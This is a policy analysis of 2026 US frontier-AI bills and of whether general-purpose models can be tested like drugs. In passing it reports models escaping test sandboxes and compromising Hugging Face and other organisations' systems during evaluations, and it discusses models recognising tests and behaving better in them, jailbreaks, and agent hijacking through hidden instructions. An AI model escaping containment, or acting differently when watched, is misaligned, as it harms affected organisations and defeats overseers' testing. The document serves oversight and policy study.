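The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses, and sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### A Department of Artificial Intelligence

Sanders and Casar introduced their bill on 23 September 2026, three weeks after announcing it. It comes closer than any other bill in Congress to creating an FDA for AI, and in some respects it is much stricter than the FDA.

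One bill would first pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had its rules and review process in place. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the pause would not automatically remove current chatbots from the market and would probably affect mainly the next generation of models.

The summary that Sanders and Casar released on 3 September gives no end date for the pause. Its length would depend on how quickly the department got started. An administration that wanted rapid AI progress would therefore have good reason to write the rules quickly, and perhaps loosely. One that wanted to stop AI altogether could prolong the pause by taking its time.

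After the pause, a developer would have to submit a plan and get permission before development, then get final approval before releasing the model to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Drugs go through a similar two-step sequence, but Congress wrote the test for drugs into the statute. Under this bill, the department would write the rules with technical advice from an expert board, so the bill's strictness would depend heavily on who ran the department.

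AI models can cause harm before they have any customers, which is an argument for requiring permission to develop them. Some of the most alarming incidents of 2026 happened before release, when an agency that reviewed only models ready for sale would not yet have looked at them. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models under testing had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations during evaluations, and Meta acknowledged a similar case, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

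The department could inspect models before release and order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. Developers would have to give the secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres, as Wilkins reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026).

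The secretary would also decide which systems count as "advanced" and could adjust the threshold as the technology changed. This flexibility is sensible because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so a threshold fixed in statute would become outdated. But it also gives one official a great deal of control over an industry. Because the penalties include long prison terms, developers would need to know the threshold well in advance, or a court might find that the law had not given fair warning.

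### What the department could not approve

The bill would also ban artificial superintelligence permanently, so no amount of safety evidence would get such a system approved.

The sponsors' definition of the AI they would ban changed within three weeks. The 3 September summary covered any system that matched or exceeded human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The sponsors' 23 September statement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead describes an AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity.

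The later wording is narrower because it requires a model to exceed people in most domains. The earlier test was matching people across a broad range of tasks, which models already on sale arguably did. The later wording still doesn't specify which people to compare a model with. A model might do better than the average adult at most written work but worse than a specialist in each subject, so whether it was illegal would depend on the comparison chosen.

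The bill lists "precursor characteristics" that fall well short of superintelligence. Roll Call's examples are the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Casar described this part of the bill as a ban, while Tom's Guide calls it a restriction. The sponsors' summary says the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a developer could fix a model and try again.

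The entry on deception seems the hardest to apply. Almost any fluent chatbot can write a convincing lie when asked, say for a character in a novel, so if that counts as the capacity to deceive, the entry covers nearly every model. A rule that counted only models that deceive their own operators during testing would cover far fewer, and the department could measure that behavior.

### Twenty years in prison, and the end of the company

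According to Tom's Guide, the 20-year maximum for breaking the rules would apply to reckless violations by certain company decision-makers and by individuals not acting for a company. Such an individual might be someone who downloads a model at home, makes it more dangerous and shares it.

A reckless person knows about a serious risk and takes it anyway without good reason, so prosecutors would not have to prove that an executive meant to break the law. This matters little when a company releases a covered model without applying, but it matters more in borderline cases. For example, an executive could be reckless if engineers warned that a model probably exceeded the department's threshold and the executive went ahead without checking. An executive who relied on careful measurements that later proved wrong would have a decent defence.

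Drug law sets a lower bar for its basic crimes. A court can convict a drug executive who had the power to prevent a violation, even if the executive knew nothing about it. But such convictions are usually for misdemeanours, which carry much lighter penalties than the 20-year maximum Sanders and Casar propose. They compare that maximum to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

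For ordinary employees, Wilkins reports, the bill includes ten-year bans on working in the industry. Such a ban could deter an AI researcher more than a remote chance of prison, and might be easier for an agency to use.

Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. Lesser penalties include losing authorisation to operate, and the government could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation.

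The government seems very unlikely to dissolve one of the country's largest companies over a single breach, because that would hurt shareholders, customers and thousands of employees who had done nothing wrong. American companies also normally get their charters from states, so a federal power to cancel them would raise legal questions. Threats that nobody expects the government to carry out don't deter much, so the lesser penalties would probably provide most of the deterrence.

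After a company was dissolved, its dangerous model would still exist as a computer file, and a liquidator selling the company's assets in the normal way could pass it to a new owner. The forfeiture rules and the department's power to supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems would prevent that.

### Who supports the bill

Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. The bill faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the same report. Since the election, progressive Democrats have pressed harder. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants a pause and a ban on superintelligence to top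 the party's agenda on its first day in control, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is also pushing the bill, according to Wilkins. It is unclear whether moderate Democrats will join them.

The technology think tank ITIF (2026) called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake", because more capable systems could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. This is a better argument against the pause and the permanent ban than against approval, since the department could in principle approve a model with those benefits. How much the public would lose depends on how long the pause lasted, which nobody can tell from the bill.

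The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on AI risks, credited the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department to seek such agreements with the State Department's help, but American developers would have to pause in the meantime.

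### Testing at the Energy Department

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill a year earlier, in September 2025. Their Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program would be part of the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories that design and maintain nuclear weapons. The programme would collect data on how likely bad outcomes are, including attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over a system, and damage to civil liberties, competition and the labour market.

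People disagree about how strictly the bill would control deployment. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) wrote that developers would have to submit their models for "testing and approval before deployment". Biometric Update describes deployment as conditional on compliance, a weaker requirement that seems closer to how the programme would work. Even so, a department that kept asking for more information could delay a launch for a long time.

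The bill treats publishing an open-source model as deployment, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a summary of the bill. So a company could not avoid the programme by giving its model away. This matters because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

As part of the programme, the Energy Department would also have to draw up a plan for permanent federal oversight, including proposals for continuous monitoring of the chips and cloud services that developers use. It would also study whether AI systems might reach superintelligence and recommend measures in response, potentially including nationalisation. Reason found that prospect ominous, but the recommendation would go to Congress, which could ignore it.

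A reasonable argument for this order is that Congress would learn what the tests can detect before deciding whether to let an agency block a model based on the results. But a model with frightening results could go on sale while the department was still writing its plan.

### The FRONTIER Act: release first, stop if necessary

Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and computer engineer, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. The bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft from June, which covered topics ranging from frontier models to the workforce.

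The duties in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) increase with the size of the developer:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it by the day of release, and must tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also register, publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it follows the plan.
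- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending must also hire a government-licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months on whether the plan and safeguards are good enough.

Hendrix notes in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the June draft had set the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue. Counting spending as well, and setting a much lower revenue threshold, covers a laboratory that has raised billions but sells very little.

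Registration requires a large developer to file a statement containing only names, addresses, owners and contact details. The developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current statement on file, and the penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day. The bill's actual licences are for the verifiers.

The verifiers would apply a test much like the FDA's. A developer's safeguards would be adequate if the expected benefits of its model outweigh the catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The bill defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by helping with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.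 A chatbot that encouraged one teenager to commit suicide would fall outside this definition.

The developer would choose its own licensed verifier, which would tempt it to choose a lenient one. The bill tries to counter this by requiring the government to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it checked turn out to have inadequate safeguards. The verifier can keep its licence if it spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored, so it has good reason to record every weakness it finds. Verifiers have less to fear from the courts, because the bill makes them immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes.

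The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the biggest developers would then have a year from the first licence to hire a verifier. Even if the department met its deadline, some of those developers might not have a verifier until about 18 months after the law passed.

The bill also lets officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it. This would protect small developers by preventing officials from gradually extending the rules to them. But if somebody worked out how to train a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

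### How an emergency order would work

The government could stop a model only if it found an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary of Commerce could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The first step would be a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the Secretary decided there was no time.

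The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a fresh finding. The developer could challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, but generally could not challenge the provisional order in court.

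An order would also cover modified versions of the model, and later models trained largely on its outputs. Otherwise a developer could retrain the model slightly and release it under another name.

Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The policy-tracking service PolicyRisk puts the maximum sentence at ten years. People could therefore go to prison under this bill too, but only after an official has told a named company to stop, so misjudging a threshold would not be enough to commit the crime.

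Trahan's summary adds that no federal official could use any other power to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would limit improvised measures like the one in June, when the administration used export controls to make Anthropic disable two models. An administration could still claim that it was acting on other grounds.

As introduced, the bill has mild remedies for poor paperwork and a very strong one for emergencies, with little in between. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praised the bill but asked for more tools to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

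### One model under three bills

An example shows how far apart the bills are. Suppose a company spends $500 million to train a model, using 5 × 10^26 operations. Over the past three years, it has spent $3 billion on AI development and taken in $800 million in revenue.

Before release, it asks 200 volunteers with some biology training to write a plan for producing a dangerous virus. Half of them can use the model and half have only the internet. Experts judge 30 of the 100 plans written with the model to be workable, and 10 of the 100 written without it. This is worrying, but it doesn't prove that the model would lead to a disaster, because producing a virus in a laboratory takes much more than a written plan.

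Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the company could not have trained the model during the pause, and afterward it would have needed the department's permission to start. The biology result looks like a precursor characteristic, so the department would presumably refuse approval until the company removed the ability.

The company might argue that it had trained the model to refuse such requests. The department would then have to decide whether a refusal that a clever user can get around counts as removal. If the executives released the model anyway, the company's test would be strong evidence that they knew the risk. That could discourage companies from running such tests, which is one reason for the department to run its own.

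The model is well over the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's computing threshold, so the company would have to join the Energy Department's programme and give officials the information they requested. The department would learn about the biology result and could warn Congress or the public. But once the company had complied, the result alone would not keep the model off the market.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the company is in the middle group. It would have published a plan setting its own limits for biological risk, and it could be fined for breaking that plan. If the plan allowed the release, the company could go ahead. It hasn't spent enough to need a government-licensed verifier, so none would have judged whether the limits were sensible. A bad test result wouldn't change this, because who checks a model depends on how much its developer has spent.

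The company would have to publish its risk assessment, but it could wait until launch day. It might have sent Commerce something earlier, because developers of this size must submit a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Still, officials could plausibly first read about the virus test after the model's public release.

The Secretary could then consider an emergency order. The group that had only internet access would provide useful evidence, because the bill counts only help that isn't publicly available. Showing that the risk is imminent would be harder. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a risk can be present even if nobody is yet building a weapon. The company would argue that, under this reading, no emergency would ever end.

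If the Secretary won at every stage, the two orders together could keep the model off the market for up to 135 days before a renewal. That might be long enough to add safeguards to a model running on the company's own servers. If the company had published the model for anyone to download, the order would come too late to do much good.

### Kill switches and Senate drafts

The same weakness affects any bill that relies on stopping models after release. On 23 July, the day the FRONTIER Act was introduced, Baeza Garcia reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026) on a separate House bill that would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky AI models. This power suits incidents like OpenAI's, where a company still controls the computers, but is much less useful against copies running on other people's machines.

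A more modest House bill would keep participation voluntary for companies, as the office of Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, stressed. Harrigan and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, want CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, to track how far AI systems can do AI research by themselves. Any federal tests before release would have to measure that ability directly, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*. Officials could also ask developers how much of their work no human had reviewed.

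In September, Senate Republican leader John Thune was working on a safety bill with Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. LaCasse, writing for the privacy association IAPP, cites a Semafor report that the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction. Support from Thune and Cruz would help Democrats get the Republican votes they need to override a veto, although both men will be in the minority from January.

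Other proposals include the Human Control Over AI Act from Ro Khanna, a California Democrat; a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington; and the AEGIS Act, a bill that Anthropic drafted.

### What might come back in January

The FRONTIER Act seems likely to return in some form, though perhaps without the same supporters. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Since then, Trahan has been working on a version that would add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors, according to Lau and colleagues. The new version would also override only state laws weaker than the federal one, whereas the July bill would override stricter ones as well. Obernolte has not endorsed the changes.

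Some Democrats also objected to the original approach. Ted Lieu had led the House's AI task force with Obernolte. He and the other chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the June draft could not serve as the basis for productive dialogue.

Even Democrats who agree on the substance may disagree about who gets to write the bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their committees' jurisdiction. As a single bill, the June draft would have gone to as many as eight committees. A proposal for a new cabinet department could easily face the same problem.

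## Can a general-purpose model be tested as a drug is?

Any bill that lets an agency block a model assumes that someone can find out beforehand whether the model is safe enough. The FDA relies on trials, which work because everyone involved knows what the drug is for. A general-purpose model has no such specific purpose, which is much of the reason it is hard to test.

### No stated use and no fixed formula

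Before a drug's main trials, the company and the FDA agree on "end points", the outcomes used to judge whether the drug worked. For a cancer drug, the end point might be survival, or tumour shrinkage as a substitute that can be measured sooner. The AI Now Institute considers the rest of the regulator's job comparatively straightforward, because reviewers only have to check the drug against the agreed end points.

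ChatGPT has no such measure. People use it to draft contracts, revise for exams and talk through a divorce, and developers of general-purpose models rarely make claims about such uses that are specific enough to test. The benefits are also hard to add up and weigh against the risks. The FDA can weigh the extra months of life from a cancer drug against side effects in the same patients, but a regulator of general-purpose models would have to weigh an hour saved by each of several million office workers against a small chance that the model helps someone attack a hospital's computers.

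An agency could avoid this by testing only for safety, as the FDA did under the 1938 Act. AI Now thinks policymakers already focus too much on harm, because nobody can judge whether a risk is worth taking without evidence of the benefit. That seems right for a hiring tool or a medical chatbot, whose seller promises a particular result. It is less convincing for a general model, because users can find out fairly quickly whether it helps them with a task like writing a letter.

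A general-purpose model also keeps changing, unlike a drug, which AI Now calls "a fixed object". An agency that insisted on a two-year trial might approve a model its developer had already retired. Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous when a deployer connects it to email, a web browser or a payment system.

### Harm before release, and copies nobody can recall

A drug in storage harms nobody, and the FDA separately controls the first tests in people. An AI model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's models did in July when they broke into Hugging Face. Developers also use models internally before selling them. A full equivalent of the drug system would therefore need to regulate testing and internal use as well as release. The government has begun to write advice on this, and a list of recent publications from the National Institute of Standards and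 Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, includes key practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation.

Open-weight models are also hard to recall. When the FDA withdraws a drug, patients run out, but people who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it. They can also remove its safeguards, as CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) notes. CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with its built-in safeguards working, so the results show how easily people could misuse it through prompts alone. An agency deciding whether to allow the release of an open-weight model should probably assume that some users will soon have a version that refuses nothing.

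Open models also limit what an agency gains by holding back a closed one. According to The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed closed systems in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten. A delay of that length still gives defenders time to fix software. But if an agency blocked an American model for a year and the rules didn't cover foreign open models, people might be able to download a comparable model before the year was up.

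### Approval as a way to get evidence

AI Now's best argument for FDA-style approval is that companies will pay for evidence about their products if they can't sell them without it. This argument holds even if the tests are imperfect. Amy Kapczynski, a law professor who advised AI Now's study, has argued that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

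AI companies already do "red teaming", in which people attack a model to look for faults. AI Now objects that the company chooses the methods and measures, and that the exercise never tests whether the product works. The FDA, by contrast, demands internal records, publishes much of what it learns and adds its own analysis, which sometimes contradicts the company's. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?* says the agency's staff gain much of their expertise from this contact with companies before approval.

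Congress could get some of this without an approval agency by requiring companies to produce the same documents while leaving them free to sell. The FRONTIER Act partly does this. But a company waiting for approval has a stronger reason to answer a reviewer's questions fully than one that only risks a fine. AI Now says that large technology firms often treat fines as a routine expense.

AI Now takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency, but it says that approval best suits the finished product in a supply chain that runs from the developer of a base model to the firms that build products on it. A reviewer can check whether a program that screens job applicants picks good candidates and treats applicants fairly. The applicants are not the program's customers and can't simply switch to another one. For base models, AI Now thinks it may be impossible to list all the potential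 harms in advance. It suggests looking to financial regulation, which deals with failures that spread from one institution to many, and requiring developers to document their base models and training data so that others can evaluate the products built on them.

*Safe before sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, applies lessons from the FDA to base models themselves. AI Now quotes its authors praising the FDA for checking products from before they are designed until after they are sold.

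The bills in Congress mostly regulate base models, where AI Now expects the FDA's method to work worst. There is a good reason to regulate them, though, because somebody who wants help with a weapon can go straight to the base model, and checking every homework helper and hiring tool would not stop them. A sensible compromise would be to test base models for a short list of severe dangers and review particular products for most other safety questions.

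### What 30 million clean tests would show

Even a short list is hard to test if the failures are rare. Suppose an agency wants to know how often a chatbot encourages a suicidal user, and runs n tests without seeing it happen. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean results is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n for large n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

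| Independent tests, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 10 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million |

Even at the last row's rate of one failure in ten million, a chatbot that has 100 million such conversations a day would fail ten times a day. If testing turned up one failure, the agency would need about 47 million tests to support the same bound.

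Computers can run 30 million conversations, but somebody has to grade them. At a minute each, grading would take 500,000 hours, or a year's work for about 250 people. Another model would have to do most of it, as already happens in some of CAISI's tests. If that model consistently missed a subtle kind of encouragement, running more tests would not reveal the problem.

The tests must also be independent of each other and resemble real use. Thirty million rewordings of the same thousand questions are not independent tests. According to Executive Gov, NIST's guidance on evaluation statistics distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, and warns that the two can differ.

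The same arithmetic applies to drug trials. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none develops liver failure, the trial shows only that the rate is probably below one in 1,000, and the FDA can approve the drug anyway. So approval for chatbots isn't ruled out just because no agency could prove before release that a chatbot's failure rate is as low as one in ten million. The bigger difference is that drug regulators have decent grounds to think a trial resembles later use. Patients don't search for a combination of foods that makes a drug lethal, and their livers react the same way in a trial as outside it.

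### Attackers, and models that recognise a test

Some AI users do look for the equivalent of a lethal drug combination. They search for jailbreaks, which are wordings that get around a model's refusals. A jailbreak might never appear in 30 million ordinary requests, yet work nearly every time for someone who knows it. Once that person posts it online, thousands of others can use it. A failure rate measured on ordinary requests is therefore a very poor measure of this danger.

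CAISI therefore also measures how much effort an attack takes. In its review of GLM-5.2, it tested whether an outsider could take over an AI agent by hiding instructions in an email, a calendar entry or a document. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked. CAISI then used an automated system to keep devising new attacks. The model resisted these for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the American closed models. Laboratories rate safes similarly, by how many minutes they resist a skilled person with tools. Such a rating is useful but goes out of date as attackers get better tools.

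A model that detects tests creates a different problem. Suppose a model behaves badly in 1% of real conversations but detects every test and behaves well in it. An agency could run 30 million tests, see no failures, and calculate an upper bound of one in ten million on the failure rate, when the true rate in real conversations is 100,000 times higher. Volkswagen deliberately did something similar by programming diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them, until regulators caught the company in 2015.

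Joe Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would correctly identify the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. This doesn't prove that models behave differently during tests, but those models are now old, and better ones may well be harder to fool. Tests built from real conversations would help, as would checking behaviour after release.

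### What the government tests now

CAISI, which the Commerce Department recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), tests for a narrow set of dangers. NIST's mission page for the center says its evaluations will focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The GLM-5.2 review covered general ability in mathematics, science and software, as well as hacking, agent hijacking, and safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. It did not examine whether the model encourages suicide or worsens delusions, the harms behind many of the calls for an FDA for AI.

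The results depended heavily on how CAISI asked. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose. It refused none of ten longer tasks that asked it, without an openly malicious framing, to build working attacks on flaws in browser software. A regulator who saw only the first set would have greatly overestimated the safeguards. That first set was also small. Even if a model refused all 30 requests, its true failure rate could still be nearly 10% by the rule of three.

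A model can also trail a rival by much more on a private test than on a public one. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software, six points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, it scored 42%, 36 points behind. GLM-5.2 may have been trained on leaked questions, or the two tests may measure different skills, since PortBench involves rewriting programs in another language. Either way, an agency that relied on a single public test could badly misjudge a model.

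CAISI's biology test measures whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are right, so it is a stand-in for the outcome people care about, much as tumour shrinkage is for survival. An "uplift" study, which compares people with and without the model, comes closer to a drug trial. The government is still working out how to run such studies, and NIST is taking comments on a draft guide until 22 February 2027. Earlier in 2026, CAISI wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations were "only beginning to emerge".

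AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, are harder to test than chatbots. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that older methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake along the way. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world, and that CAISI has stopped publishing its research. Outsiders therefore can't easily check whether CAISI's private reviews predict what happens after release.

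On this evidence, current tests are better at showing that a model can do something dangerous than at showing that it won't.

### Thresholds, safety cases and staged release

Capability thresholds use this strength. Testers check whether a model can do something dangerous, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without help, and a model that can must meet extra requirements. They don't have to estimate a one-in-ten-million failure rate. The June 2026 executive order sets a threshold for hacking ability, but the steps it triggers are voluntary.

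A threshold works only if testers bring out a model's full ability. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics using a short set of instructions from the developer, and scores were 5–10% lower without them. A model could fall just short of a threshold in the laboratory and exceed it a week later because a user had found a better prompt. Secrecy makes such errors harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets and applies the June order's threshold, with no outside expert to check the work. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres do the assessments.

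A model that crosses a threshold might still be safe enough to sell if it has good safeguards. A developer could argue this in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988.

For a model that can help design a virus, the main claim might be that releasing it would not noticeably raise the risk of an attack. The developer could support this by showing that filters block dangerous requests, that skilled testers spent a month failing to get past them, and that staff would spot and ban an account that kept trying. It would also have to commit to keeping the weights private, since anyone with a copy could switch the filters off. A reviewer would challenge the weakest step, perhaps by asking whether the testers knew virology.

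A safety case suits AI better than a standard trial in some ways, because it can draw on facts about the company and its security as well as test results. But the company writes the case and wants approval. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. An AI agency would need reviewers who were able and willing to reject a flawed case even when it was well presented.

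Staged release lets a developer learn from real use before everyone has access. On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. If 10,000 early users each have ten conversations a day, they produce three million in a month, and a month without failures would suggest fewer than one failure per million conversations. That assumes the company notices every failure and that early users resemble later ones. Approved partners probably don't, since few of them will be suicidal teenagers or criminals.

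Developers can stage the release of open weights too. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, the British and American institutes tested the model's hacking ability (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). An agency could require an interval like this, preferably longer than eleven days.

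### Examining software as hospitals examine doctors

The FDA has had to consider the same problems within medicine. In an August 2026 discussion paper, it acknowledges that the usual way of testing medical software, on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, may be impractical for generative AI because the range is too large (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The FDA proposes a "competency assessment" based partly on the way doctors qualify, which also relies on exams that can't cover every patient they will meet.

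The paper applies this idea to the finished product that a patient or doctor would use, not to the base model alone. That agrees with AI Now's view of where approval fits. It is also consistent with the advice of Rob van der Veer, an AI security specialist, who told Goldman that testing can expose a model's obvious weaknesses, but that engineers should design the surrounding system assuming the model can still fail.

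How much evidence the FDA asked for would depend on how much the product does by itself, from giving general information to acting without supervision, and on how bad the consequences of a wrong answer could be. The benchmarks correspond roughly to a doctor's written exams. For the clinical confirmation that follows, *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists options including past patient data, actors playing patients, and "shadow deployment".

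A chatbot that tells people with chest pain whether to go to hospital could be tested in stages. It would first answer exam questions about heart disease, then talk to actors who describe symptoms from a script. Next it might run alongside the nurses on a hospital's telephone line, without any patient seeing its advice. Researchers could then count how often it would have told someone having a heart attack to stay at home. That count is a measurable outcome for a stated use, much like a drug trial's end point.

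The comparison with doctors has limits. A student who passes a cardiology exam can almost certainly also read a clock and remember what the patient said a minute ago, but a model that passes may lack such basic abilities. A dangerous blind spot in a model also harms more patients than one in a single doctor, because the model repeats the error in every hospital that uses it.

The maker of such a chatbot will often build it on another company's model, which could later change. According to Katten (2026), a law firm's summary, monitoring after sale may have to cover the underlying model as well as the maker's own. The paper also includes a question about master files, which let a supplier give the FDA confidential technical information for reviewers to consult when they assess another company's product. A base-model developer could use one to show the FDA how its model works without revealing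 this to every customer.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. For example, clinicians could review samples of a product's answers, and the maker could repeat the benchmarks at intervals. Lenz says the FDA's device centre has suggested such a trade before but has been reluctant to make it. She also points out that the paper doesn't explain how makers should specify what a generative product must do, which they would need to settle before anyone could set a pass mark.

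None of this is policy yet, and FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The scheme would cover only products that count as medical devices. In 2024 the glucose sensor maker Dexcom added a generative AI feature that gives wellness recommendations. The company said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA before release, according to MedTech Dive. A general chatbot can answer the same question about chest pain as a specialised medical one, but it probably would not have to pass these tests as long as its developer didn't market it for medical use.

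## What would approval cost, and who would control it?

Officials at an agency that approves products have much more to fear from letting something harmful through than from holding up something useful. Patients injured by a bad drug know what hurt them, and Congress can find out who approved it, while patients who would have recovered on a drug still under review usually never hear of it. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, complained that Congress had held countless hearings to criticise approvals and, as far as he could tell, none on a failure to approve. President Kennedy gave Frances Kelsey a medal for holding up thalidomide, an honour officials don't receive for approving a good drug a year early.

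The pressure can reverse when patients know that a delay affects them. In October 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency did speed up. But in most cases the incentives favour caution, and economists have argued for fifty years about how much harm that caution does.

### The price of the 1962 drug law

Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, studied the law that made companies prove their drugs worked. Companies introduced about 40 drugs with new active ingredients a year in the decade before the law, and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used the earlier years to predict how many drugs would have appeared without the law, and attributed the whole shortfall to it. He estimated what the missing drugs would have been worth to patients and subtracted the money the law had saved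 them from wasting on useless ones. By his estimate, the net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on all American spending on drugs.

Both halves of that calculation can be disputed. The number of new drugs had started falling before 1962, and it fell abroad too. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had lighter rules, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978). Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America and about threefold in Britain. So the law cannot explain the whole drop, though the gap between the two countries suggests that the law roughly doubled the cost of developing a drug.

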